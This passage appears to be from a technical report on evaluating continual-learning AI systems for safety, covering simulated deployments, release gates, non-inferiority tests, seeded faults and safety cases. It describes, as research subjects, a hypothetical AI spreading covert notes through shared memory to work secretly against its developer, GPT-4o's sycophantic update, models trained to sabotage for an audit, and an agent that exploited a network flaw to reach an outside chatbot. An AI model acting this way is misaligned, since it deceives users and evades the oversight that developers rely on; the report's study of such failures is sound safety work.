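A company with old logs and checkpoints could check such a simulation against a past deployment instead of waiting for a new one. It could start from last January's checkpoint, simulate six months of learning, and compare the predicted behaviour with that of the checkpoints it saved during those six months. For a fair test, it would have to build the simulated customers using only data collected before January.

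The simulation could be very expensive. Running 20 copies for 26 weeks, each with 100,000 chats a week, would require 52 million chats, 40 times as many as OpenAI analysed. With 1,000 chats a week per copy, the total would fall to 520,000, but an unusual event that happens about once a week in the real product would happen to each copy only about once in two years.

### The objection that months of experience cannot be built in advance

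*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a Redwood Research essay by Alex Mallen, presents the most direct challenge to long simulations. It describes a hypothetical AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Occasionally, an instance leaves a note in a shared memory that people cannot read, encouraging later instances to share this concern. Over time, the concern grows strong enough for the system to work secretly against the developer.

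An evaluator could fill a memory with as many invented notes as the real one will hold. But the real notes will have built up over months in which instances kept some, ignored others and wrote new ones in response. Mallen argues that an evaluator may be unable to reproduce this history, especially if the harmful behaviour emerges only after far more use than any test can include. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* repeats the objection and adds that, even if invented memories were good enough, they would make testing more expensive.

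A short test could miss harmful notes that selection gradually makes more common. Suppose one in 10,000 notes encourages a harmful goal, and these notes become 5% more common relative to the others each round. After 50 rounds they would make up about 0.1% of the memory, and a test that stopped there would probably find nothing wrong. After 200 rounds they would make up 63%.

The objection is strongest for a large memory that many instances share and that people cannot read. It is much weaker if each customer's copy has its own memory, since each copy may handle only a few dozen chats in total, and an evaluator can simulate them all. Some failures also appear early. The customer service agent tested by Shao and colleagues collapsed within 60 conversations. Mallen describes the threat as speculative and knows of no clear real example.

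### Smaller updates, staged release and tests of live copies

One response is to keep the system close to the version that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift and retesting it automatically when it reaches the limit. The sequence by Subramani, Arike and co-authors includes a related idea for weight updates. The learner writes each answer until its word choices have diverged from the released checkpoint's by more than a set amount, and then the checkpoint takes over. This would leave the learner free to differ only where its new knowledge matters most. The limit is hard to choose because even a small change to some behaviours can do great harm.

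Developers could also keep the learning system inside the company and release only fixed snapshots of it, after testing each one. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as plausible for systems whose updates have no limit. The company would still have to test the internal system, because it would keep learning and might do sensitive work such as writing the company's code.

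The most complete answer to the objection is to test copies of the live system, whose memories come from real use. The evaluator copies a checkpoint together with its memory, turns learning off and runs the tests. Mallen notes that repeated audits take substantial resources, and that the audit team may already be busy with the next model. Such tests also find problems only after they have arisen. To anticipate problems, the evaluator could start a simulation from the live copy and run it over the next few weeks, so that only those weeks of history would need to be made up.

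Mallen also suggests planting harmful notes in an artificial memory to see whether they spread, rather than waiting for such notes to arise. If each planted note leads to R new ones per round on average, the idea spreads when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below. Distinguishing an R of 1.05 from an R of 1 would take about 3,100 planted notes, assuming the number of new notes follows a Poisson distribution. The test needs only one round instead of 200, but it covers only the kinds of note that the evaluator thought to plant.

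Other measures limit the damage if a harmful idea does spread. A developer can divide the memory into separate banks, delete it periodically, or use a copy of the model without the memory to monitor the copy that has it. The monitor would not have learned anything from the memory, but it might miss a bad action because it lacked the context.

### Smaller projects that researchers could start now

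The fourth post in the sequence by Subramani, Arike and co-authors proposes several tests that don't require simulating a whole deployment. It supports the sandboxes and predictors that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe, but leaves open whether anyone can overcome the two obstacles. It also suggests a benchmark for how easily people can read what a system has learned. Such a benchmark might draw attention to small differences between similar methods and away from the large difference between learning stored as text and learning stored in weights.

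Most of the other tests concern changes in goals. In one, researchers train a model to pursue different goals in different situations, then watch how it chooses when those goals conflict. In a version that adds learning, researchers have the model choose between two principles, such as reducing suffering and following instructions, and show it the outcome. The model reflects on what it should do differently, writes examples of the new behaviour, and trains on them. Repeating this would show whether its priorities stabilise or keep changing.

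Another project tests which written principles survive reflection. A model receives a short list of principles and may revise it. The revised list then goes to a new copy of the model, and this repeats until the copies stop changing it. Researchers could compare a consistent list with a contradictory one, or train the model on its own reasoning about the changes. If a list soon changes into a different one, it would be a poor starting point for a system that stores its conclusions.

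Researchers can also test how new knowledge affects a model's values. They could train a model on invented reports of a new kind of animal on the Pitcairn Islands and see whether it gives that animal's welfare as much weight as other animals' welfare. They could also take a model trained only on old texts and tell it about a later breakthrough in philosophy. If the model changes its values only when the prompt spells out the implications, this would suggest new facts alone are unlikely to shift its goals. If it works out the implications unprompted, tests of a continual learner would need to keep measuring its values as its knowledge grows.

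## Testing the release gate

Tests and simulations protect users only if a bad result can stop an update. The release gate, which determines whether an update is released, can go wrong even when every measurement is accurate, for example by comparing the update with the wrong version.

### What a gate does

For the pharmacy chain's chatbot, a gate could work like this each week:

1. The training team submits a candidate update and stores a copy of the current system, including its weights, memory and system prompt.
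2. Testers run the candidate and the reference model on the same prompts.
3. A rule written in advance turns the results into a decision to release, hold or reject.
4. After a release, the company monitors real chats and goes back to a stored version if something is wrong.

A gate holds an update when the evidence is unclear or missing. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, describe a platform that does not release a change automatically if nobody has measured the judge's reliability or if the old version is gone. It records the reason so that a person can decide. The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), built for a small model that trains itself, counts an unmeasured check as a failed one. Without such a rule, a test that crashed could be mistaken for one that found no problems.

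Rollback works best from a stored copy. Wang and Qi edited the prompt of a simulated airline agent, and restoring the saved prompt brought its behaviour back to within normal variation. When they had a model write a replacement prompt instead, three attempts left the behaviour measurably different. Even a perfect rollback cannot undo what the agent has already done. While the edited prompts were live, they changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. The previous release may also contain the fault, so the company should keep several older versions.

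The company also needs a rule for when to roll back. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates an upper limit on the current error rate from a small, labeled random sample of recent cases. If the limit exceeds a threshold, the system hands cases to people and can then roll back or retrain the model. The experiments mainly used image data.

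A company that rents a model from a provider has less control, because the provider may change the model without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that such companies write down how the model is allowed to behave and run their own gate.

### Why "no significant change" is not enough

A gate could release every update unless a statistical test finds a significant loss of safety. Under that rule, a weaker test makes release easier, and a test with five prompts would block almost no updates.

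A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the update. The company states the largest loss it would accept, ε, before it sees any results, and releases the update only if the data rule out a larger loss:

D − 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε

D is the measured change in the share of safe answers, and SE is its standard error. The 1.645 limits the chance of releasing an update whose true loss is ε or more to about 5%.

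Suppose the company tolerates a loss of 0.5 percentage points and tests 3,000 harmful prompts. The candidate's answers turn unsafe on 12 prompts and safe on 9, a change of −0.1 points. The standard error is about √(12 + 9) / 3,000, or 0.15 points, so the lower limit is −0.35 points and the update passes. With only 1,000 prompts, of which 4 turn unsafe and 3 turn safe, the measured change is the same but the lower limit is −0.54 points, and the gate holds the update. A test for significant harm would let both through. (With counts this small, an exact test is better than the approximation.)

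If the upper limit is below −0.5 points, the gate rejects the update. After a hold, the company can test more prompts, but it should decide how many in advance, because adding prompts until the update passes will sometimes produce a pass by luck.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) calculate how much the two rules can differ. When the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10, an update that lowers a score by 20 points passes the significance rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

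They also simulated an update that had lost 2.2 points in one of 32 categories, against a tolerance of 2, with 512 test examples per category. The significance rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. This was a hard case, and the significance rule would do better against a large loss. Its high release rate was partly due to the usual correction for running many tests, which makes each test less sensitive. With a single category, which needs no correction, the significance rule still released the update in 92.7% of trials.

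A non-inferiority gate that requires every category to pass needs no such correction. It releases a harmful update only if the update passes the test in the category that got worse, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other categories there are. However, a safe update must also pass every test, so the gate holds back more safe updates. Checking only the average would avoid this, but *SAGE* (2026) found that such gates let through lasting losses that don't show up in the average.

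A non-inferiority gate releases nothing when it has too little test data. Zhang and colleagues tested their gate on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The candidates were slightly more accurate on average than the original network, but the gate rejected all of them because there were only 35 to 37 test images per digit.

### Comparing with the right version

How strict a 0.5-point tolerance is depends on which model the gate compares each update with. If it uses the previous checkpoint, 50 updates can lose a total of 50 × 0.5 = 25 points, so a chatbot that handled 99% of harmful requests safely could fall to 74% without ever failing the gate. If the gate compares every update with the reference model instead, the fiftieth update can still score at most 0.5 points below it.

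Measurement error raises this limit. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that the total loss after any number of updates is at most the tolerance plus twice the largest measurement error. With a tolerance of 0.5 points and a largest error of 0.3 points, the limit is 1.1 points. The proof requires test data that was not used in the training process.

Hamm and Zhang also had a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt for reasoning tasks. Without a fixed point of comparison, 13 of 30 runs had at least one deployed version that lost the ability to do a category of task while the average score rose. The loss never appeared in the final version, so a test at the end would have missed it. With a fixed comparison, no deployed version lost a category in any of 30 runs.

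Statisticians who study drug trials call this kind of decline bio-creep. Each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one, so quality can fall over a series of approvals. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software that keeps changing. The table gives the final sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software detects.

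| The gate compares each update with | Updates that slowly get worse | Updates that improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| (No updates) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

The second column of results shows the weakness of comparing updates only with the first version. Once the software had improved to about 80%, a version at 75% was a clear step back, yet it still beat the first version. A gate can avoid this problem by also comparing each update with the best level reached so far. That level is the better standard for needless refusals, where a product may improve a lot after release. Refusals that start at 99% have little room to improve, so the comparison with the first version matters most for them.

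### A year of weekly tests

Suppose a gate blocks an update whenever a test shows harm at the 5% level, and all 52 weekly updates in a year are harmless. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the expected number is 2.6. (The one or two a year mentioned earlier came from a two-sided test, in which half the false results are apparent improvements.) Using the same prompts every week would make false alarms cluster but wouldn't change their expected number.

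Staff who see several false alarms a year may start to override the gate. To reduce false alarms, the company could retest each blocked update on new prompts and reject it only if it fails again. That lowers the chance of at least one false rejection in a year to 12%. But if one test catches 80% of harmful updates, requiring two failures catches only 64%.

In a non-inferiority gate, the 5% is the risk of releasing an update that should have failed, and this risk also builds up over repeated releases. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing a total error budget among the releases. To keep the risk for the whole year below 5%, each of the 52 tests would run at about the 0.1% level and need about two and a half times as many prompts to keep the same power.

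### What a driving benchmark adds

The benchmark *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares an updated planner, the software that chooses a self-driving car's path, with the deployed version. It trains the deployed planner on seven groups of driving scenes in turn, then scores it in 20-second simulations.

An update counts as "better" if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above zero, "worse" if it lies below, and "no detectable change" if it includes zero. Li and colleagues warn that "no detectable change" does not prove that the two versions perform equally well, and one of their results shows why. On 56 scenarios, a planner trained with replay showed no detectable change, scoring 0.828 against 0.823 for the deployed version. On 630 scenarios, it scored lower than the deployed version, 0.820 against 0.851.

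The choice of comparison mattered too. These are the average changes over 12 runs with a planner called PlanTF, whose deployed version scored 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Comparison | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Just after learning each group, against the deployed planner | −0.130 | −0.245 to −0.015 |
| Backward transfer (end of the stream, against just after learning each group) | −0.007 | −0.096 to +0.086 |
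| End of the stream, against the deployed planner | −0.135 | −0.228 to −0.047 |

The final planner was clearly worse than the deployed one, but backward transfer showed no detectable change. Backward transfer only measures changes after the planner finishes learning each group, and the damage had already happened by then. Gains and losses on groups learned earlier also nearly cancelled out, with the planners losing 116 passes and gaining 117.

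This point also applies to language models, because TRACE defines backward transfer in the same way. If a chatbot's first update damages its refusals, a measure that starts after that update will miss the damage. The Safety Delta avoids this problem because it starts from the released model.

Comparing the planner's path with the one a human driver took takes less compute than simulation, but the planner's choices don't affect what happens next. A gate based on either of two such measures would have approved 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, all of which scored below the deployed planner in simulation. This second finding probably also applies to language-model agents, because scoring their single answers to fixed prompts has the same limitation.

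We can infer little about language models from the size of the losses, because the two planners have only 2 million and 6 million parameters, learn by imitating human drivers, and have no refusal behavior to lose.

### An update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

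OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the released update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users'. People seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off. No test in the gate measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed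 the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

No test measured the behaviour that went wrong, so more prompts would not have helped. The A/B test was poorly suited to detect it because it relied partly on the same user approval that the training had rewarded.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the rollback could not take back advice users had already received.

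OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from a tester's judgement. It started adding sycophancy tests to the gate, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had also promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

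If a release gate has a "hold" option, the company can respond to a tester's vague doubt by delaying the update while someone writes a test for the suspected behaviour. A test for sycophancy, for example, could send the model the same question from two simulated users with opposite opinions and check whether it agrees with both.

### Planting faults to test the gate

If a release gate has never blocked an update, the updates may all have been safe, or the gate may be failing to detect harmful ones. An experimenter can test this by submitting deliberately harmful updates, called seeded faults, among harmless ones. The harmless updates are necessary because a gate that rejects everything would also catch every fault. The people who run the gate should not know which updates are seeded, and a separate safeguard should keep those updates from reaching users.

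A gate that catches 95% of faults would have a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of stopping all 59 seeded faults. Stopping all 59 therefore supports a catch rate above 95%, by the same reasoning as the limit for harmful prompts. A single miss would lower the supported rate to about 92%.

The 59 faults have to be separate. In Wang and Qi's tests, an AI judge wrongly approved four failed conversations, all attempts at the same task. Similarly, testing the gate on 59 chatbots trained on slightly different collections of bad dosage advice would teach us little more than testing it on one.

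The result also applies only to the kinds of fault the experimenter seeded. A good set of faults would draw on known ways of losing safety, such as training without replay, rewarding users' approval, storing a misleading memory, or dropping a rule from a summary. It should include weak versions of each, because a gate that catches a total loss of safety may miss a loss just beyond the tolerance.

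*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports a small test of a release gate on assistants that process support tickets. The gate blocked a variant without key safety constraints and another that was biased in where it sent tickets. Removing the constraints lowered the policy score by more than 90 percentage points, a drop that almost any gate would detect.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test at Anthropic. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. Working with an automated auditing agent, an auditor who did not know which models were which correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the bad behaviour in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the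 evidence. The auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Catching three out of three is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37%, and nobody had trained these models to hide their sabotage.

Seeded faults can also show whether an extra test is worth having. If two tests each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both. But *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the second test adds nothing if it misses the same faults as the first.

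Testing the gate is worth repeating, because a gate can stop working without any error message. Wang and Qi's platform used an AI judge to decide whether a set of training data was varied enough. Its instructions were to penalise data dominated by a few tasks, but it gave the same score, 0.250, in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. A quick check is to remove the property a test should measure and see whether the score changes.

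Red-teamers look for faults that nobody thought to seed. A team that did not design the gate tries to get a harmful update through it in a sandbox, with only the access that a real attacker or a careless employee would have. The team should report that access and the effort it spent, as testers should for poisoning. It can add whatever gets through to the set of seeded faults. After a repair, the team should search again from scratch, as testers should for jailbreaks after each update.

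### How a test set wears out

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of an update, all of which answer 2% of harmful requests unsafely, and tests each on 1,000 harmful requests. By chance alone, the measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will appear to have a rate of about 1.2%, but its real rate after release will still be 2%.

Choosing among many candidates can also make a sound statistical test unreliable. Zhang and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 slightly harmful candidates, each tested at the 5% level. Releasing any candidate that passed let a harmful one through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A company can also avoid the problem by using separate data to choose one candidate and submitting only that one to the gate.

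Reusing the prompts every week adds another problem, because each result influences the next candidate. A team that sees which prompts failed may add similar ones to the replay data. The model then improves more on the test than on the requests the test represents.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured this wear in an experiment on accuracy. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest land, and the same 2,000 examples were used to test them throughout. Under common rules for accepting changes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on new data. Sun and colleagues' own rule accepted no such changes. Under this rule, the model sees only whether a change passed, not the scores, and changes need stronger evidence to pass in later rounds. The rule accepted 3.2 changes per run, compared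 with 13.0 under a rule that took the best score each time, but the program improved by about 7 points under both.

They add that reused benchmarks often mislead people less in practice than the worst-case theory predicts. But a safety gate with a tolerance of only half a point has less room for error than most benchmarks.

### Hidden and refreshed tests

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) proposes a similar remedy, in which the developer learns only whether a modification passed. Even these results slowly reveal something about the test. Hamm and Zhang calculate that the number of prompts a hidden set needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates approved with it before it is replaced. A system updated nearly every week would soon need more prompts than a fixed set contains.

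The pharmacy chain could therefore give its training team full access to a development set of prompts, to use freely. A separate team would hold the gate's hidden set and report only the decision. Each month, that team would replace a quarter of the hidden prompts with new ones based on recent chats and pass the old ones to the training team, which could then see what had failed. The chain would also have to run every new prompt on the reference model, because otherwise harder prompts would look like a loss of safety.

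Keeping the test prompts secret slows repairs, because the training team learns that an update failed but not why. The testers could reveal the category of the failed prompts and a few examples, provided they then retire those examples from the test.

The third set would stay sealed except for an occasional audit of the gate's past decisions. *PACE* (2026) has a fresh pool of this kind, which it never uses to decide whether to accept a change. If updates that passed the hidden set keep doing worse on the sealed one, the hidden set is no longer a reliable test and the company should replace all of it.

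## A complete experiment, and what each outcome would show

The illustrative experiment below combines the streams, measures and gates described so far. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are assumptions about the pharmacy chain's chatbot. It can test the retention, method and process claims, but not the open-ended claim.

### Six versions of one chatbot

The chatbot runs on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with about 30 billion parameters. It can look up orders, issue refunds and answer questions about medicines. Open weights let the experimenter save every checkpoint and let other teams repeat the study. A much smaller model would cost less, but Ji and colleagues found that safety initially fell faster in larger models, so results from a smaller one might be too encouraging.

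Each run simulates 52 weeks. Every week the chatbot holds 5,000 chats with simulated customers, who rate its answers, and then trains on the answers they approved of. Each run takes its topics from a different stretch of the chain's logs and uses different simulated customers and random seeds. Nobody tuned the safeguards on these streams.

| Version | How it learns | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | It doesn't | 1 |
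| Plain | Trains weekly on approved answers, with no safeguards | 10 |
| Engineered | Adds a filter, 5% safety data, a limit on each update and a release gate | 59 |
| No safety data | As engineered, with ordinary chats in place of the safety data | 10 |
| No gate | As engineered, but every update reaches customers | 10 |
| All at once | Trains once on all the chats from a plain run, shuffled | 10 |

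Comparing the plain version with the frozen one shows whether the stream reduces safety at all. The frozen model is also a check on the measurements. Its weights never change, so if its score moves by more than chance would explain, the judge or the test software has probably changed.

The all-at-once version isolates the effect of order, because it trains on the same chats as a plain run for the same number of steps. If only the plain run loses safety, training on one week at a time caused the loss. If both lose the same amount, the content of the chats is more likely the cause, and the company should check its filter and reward. The comparison does not remove the feedback loop, since the later chats come from a plain model that may already have been getting worse.

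The engineered and plain versions differ in all four safeguards, so the gap between them measures the safeguards' combined effect. Removing only the safety data from the engineered version shows how much that data adds. But the version without it still has a gate, which might keep it safe by blocking most of its updates, so the experimenter has to compare the candidates that go into the gate as well as the checkpoints that come out.

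The experimenter can test the gate by reusing ten of the engineered runs, picked at random beforehand. Removing the gate makes no difference until it first blocks an update, so the experimenter can copy the run at that point and let the copy release every update. If the gate never blocks an update, the company needs to introduce faults deliberately to test it.

### A safety test fixed in advance

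Before the first update, the experimenter gives an outside party the test prompts, the judge's instructions and the definition of a bad run. Every weekly checkpoint then faces the same test:

- 3,000 harmful requests, half of them on topics that the safety data leave out
- 1,000 harmless requests that need the same skills
- 500 honesty questions, asked once neutrally and once with a reason to lie
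- 1,000 questions about things the chats could have taught the chatbot
- 200 tasks with tools, which the judge scores on the chatbot's actions

This produces 6,000 short answers and 200 longer tasks. The prompts must not overlap with the gate's hidden set. Every 13 weeks the experimenter also searches for new jailbreaks, repeats part of the test with it explicitly labeled as a test, and has people read a blinded sample of answers.

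In this example, a run is bad if any checkpoint that reaches customers gives unsafe answers to harmful requests at least 2 percentage points more often than the released model did, such as 4% of the time instead of 2%. The other measures need their own limits. The experimenter also sets a minimum for learning, such as 80% of the plain version's improvement over the frozen model on the questions about new material.

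### Why the run is the unit

One run produces 156,000 answers to harmful requests, but they all come from one chatbot with one history. The company wants to know what would happen with a different year of customers, and the run is only a single observation for that question. Even if every answer were safe, the experimenter couldn't use the 3/n rule to conclude that the rate of harmful answers would be below 0.002% after a different year.

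Counting weekly checkpoints separately does not help, because each one is trained from the previous week's weights. If a misleading rating makes the model unsafe in week 20 and nothing repairs it, the 33 weekly tests from then on all fail for the same reason.

The standard error of an average over r runs, with m prompts in each, shows how little extra prompts can do:

SE² = σ²_run / r + σ²_prompt / (rm)

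Here σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_prompt is the standard deviation of a single answer's score. Suppose a third of answers are unsafe on average and σ_run is 12 points, about the variation that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found across task orders with Llama. One run with 240 prompts then has a standard error of 12.4 points. Increasing the number of prompts to 24,000 lowers it only to 12.0, while averaging four runs of 240 prompts each lowers it to 6.2.

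A claim about trajectories therefore depends on the number of independent runs. If none of r runs goes bad, the exact formula used earlier for harmful prompts gives a 95% upper limit on b, the share of all runs that would go bad:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/r)

If none of three runs goes bad, the upper limit on the share of such deployments that would go bad is 63%. If none of 59 does, the limit is about 5%. One bad run among the 59 raises it to 7.8%, and bringing it back to 5% would take 93 runs in total, with no further failures. The experimenter should decide beforehand whether to allow the extra runs.

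The 5% limit holds only if the 59 runs are random draws from the histories that the claim covers. Replaying one log with different seeds would understate the variation. Runs that begin with deliberately misleading customers are useful, but belong in a separate set. All the runs also rely on the same simulator, and the limit does not account for its flaws.

Ten runs can be enough for the other versions, because they only have to reveal a large difference. If two of the ten runs without safety data go bad and none of the 59 engineered runs does, the probability of a split that uneven arising by chance is about 2%. The gate comparison is less sensitive, because each copy shares part of its history with its original. Five copies would have to go bad while their originals stayed safe. If the gate makes no difference, the probability of that is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

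### What the experiment would cost

Suppose each model costs $1 per million tokens to run, counting both the text it reads and the text it writes. A typical chat is 2,000 tokens long, and both the chatbot and the simulated customer process it.

| Weekly work in one engineered run | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chats | 20 million | $20 |
| Training on the chats | 10 million | $5 |
| 6,000 short test answers, with judging | 12 million | $12 |
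| 200 tool tasks | 10 million | $10 |
| The gate's own tests | 8 million | $8 |

The training cost is estimated with a common rule of thumb that each token takes six operations per parameter. For 30 billion parameters and 10 million tokens, that is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 75 minutes on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. At $3 an hour, this costs about $4, which is rounded up in the table.

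The total is $55 per simulated week, or $2,860 for a full run. The whole experiment would cost about $250,000 in computing and produce up to 4,628 weekly checkpoints and nearly 28 million short test answers. Different prices or longer chats could easily change that cost by a factor of three. It also doesn't include people's time. Reading 50 answers at each of five checkpoints in 89 runs would take about 370 hours at a minute per answer. If a simulated week takes three hours, a run lasts six and a half days, and all the engineered runs can happen in parallel.

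The number of engineered runs has the largest effect on the bill:

| Engineered runs, none bad | Upper limit on the share of bad runs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $3,000 |
| 3 | 63% | $9,000 |
| 10 | 26% | $29,000 |
| 20 | 14% | $57,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $169,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $855,000 |

A budget of $36,000 would pay for ten engineered runs, three plain runs and the frozen model. If all three plain runs became unsafe and none of the engineered runs did, that would be good evidence that the safeguards help. It would not show which safeguard made the difference, and ten runs would be too few to rule out that a quarter of engineered runs become unsafe.

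Testing every fourth week would save about $76,000 across the full experiment, but it could miss a bad checkpoint that a later update repairs. Testing only at the end would have missed such a checkpoint in Hamm and Zhang's experiment. Stopping each run after 13 weeks would cut its cost by three-quarters but miss any collapse that takes longer to develop. Using 300 harmful prompts instead of 3,000 is not worthwhile, because it would save only a tenth of the cost and could cause many false alarms. With 300 prompts, if sampling alone changes the result on 2% of them, as many as half of safe runs would appear to have become 2 points worse at some point in the year.

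### From outcome to conclusion

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Plain runs go bad, and all 59 engineered runs stay safe and learn well | The safeguards together work, and fewer than about 5% of histories like these should go bad |
| The engineered runs stay safe, but their ungated copies go bad | The process claim has support, but the training method alone is not enough |
| The ungated copies stay safe too | The training method has support, and the gate still needs a test with seeded faults |
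| Candidates get worse only without the safety data | The safety data prevent the loss, at least at a 5% share |
| Engineered runs stay safe only on topics in the safety data | The system keeps what it rehearses and may lose the rest |
| Engineered runs lose safety steadily, but more slowly than plain ones | Erosion carries over, and the safeguards only delay it |
| Plain runs stay safe as well | The stream may be too mild, and the experiment has not tested the safeguards |
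| Engineered runs stay safe but learn little | The experiment has not shown that the system can learn safely |
| Scores improve only on tests labelled as tests | The model is probably learning to recognise tests |
| The frozen model's score shifts | The measurements are unreliable until someone finds the cause |

If the plain runs stay safe, the result is easy to misreport. A company that ran only the engineered version would see 59 safe runs and credit its safeguards, although the chatbot would have stayed safe without them. Those runs still support the retention claim for this stream, and the company can reasonably rely on that claim while its customers stay the same.

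Ten safe plain runs do not prove that the stream is harmless. If each plain run has a 10% chance of going bad, all ten will stay safe 35% of the time. The experimenter can add plain runs, or make the stream harsher by including more borderline requests and more customers who reward rule-breaking. Once some plain runs go bad, the experimenter runs the engineered version on the same harsher stream. The harsher stream tests the safeguards properly, but its share of bad runs no longer estimates what would happen with ordinary customers, so the report should give the results for both streams.

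A learner can also stay safe because it hardly changes. Suppose the frozen model answers 40% of the questions about new material correctly, the plain version 80% and the engineered version 45%. The engineered version made only an eighth of the plain version's improvement, well below the 80% minimum. The gate's records help explain why. If the gate blocked most updates, they may have been unsafe or the gate may have been too strict. If it let most of them through, the limit on each update was probably too tight. Loosening that limit and repeating the runs would show whether the chatbot stays safe once it learns.

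### What outside reviewers ask for

Developers increasingly set out evidence of this kind in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, and acknowledges that AI will be harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power.

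The guidelines also call for a dissent report, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team writes it, looking for weaknesses in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team must reply. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to verify the case's claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI plans to pause every run that relies on it. OpenAI was still implementing these recommendations when it published them.

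For the pharmacy chain, the claim could be that the model becomes unsafe in fewer than 5% of year-long histories like the simulated ones. The 59 runs would support this claim only for the same base model, training method, tools and kind of customer. A dissenter might object that the simulated customers are too polite, and put the true share at 15%. The team could answer by comparing the simulated customers' ratings with those of real customers.

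OpenAI wrote its guidelines for large training runs, which eventually end. A continual learner keeps training, so a rule that applies before training continues would apply to every update. Writing a new safety case each week would be impractical, but one case could cover a year of updates if it states which changes would invalidate it.

The guidelines also call for experiments to find the cause of serious misalignment, by removing one ingredient of the training or by resampling. Saved checkpoints make both possible. If an engineered run becomes seriously misaligned in week 30, the experimenter can restart it ten times from the week 29 checkpoint with different seeds. If nine of the ten become misaligned, the cause was probably already in the data or the weights. If only one does, chance played a large part.

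In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review, which also covers the safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

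A developer cannot isolate a system during training if it learns while serving customers. With weekly updates, the developer can avoid part of this problem by training each candidate offline and releasing only the checkpoint that passes testing. A chatbot that rewrites its own memory during a chat has no offline stage between learning and use.

The experiment also needs to be isolated, especially because some plain runs are expected to become unsafe. 日本時事新聞 describes an incident on September 20 in which an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. In an experiment on continual learning, such an escape would also spoil the data, because the model would be learning from something outside its stream.

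### Repeating the experiment as models improve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk. These arguments concern models that are no longer learning, but they raise a problem for any test of whether a model stays safe as it learns. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

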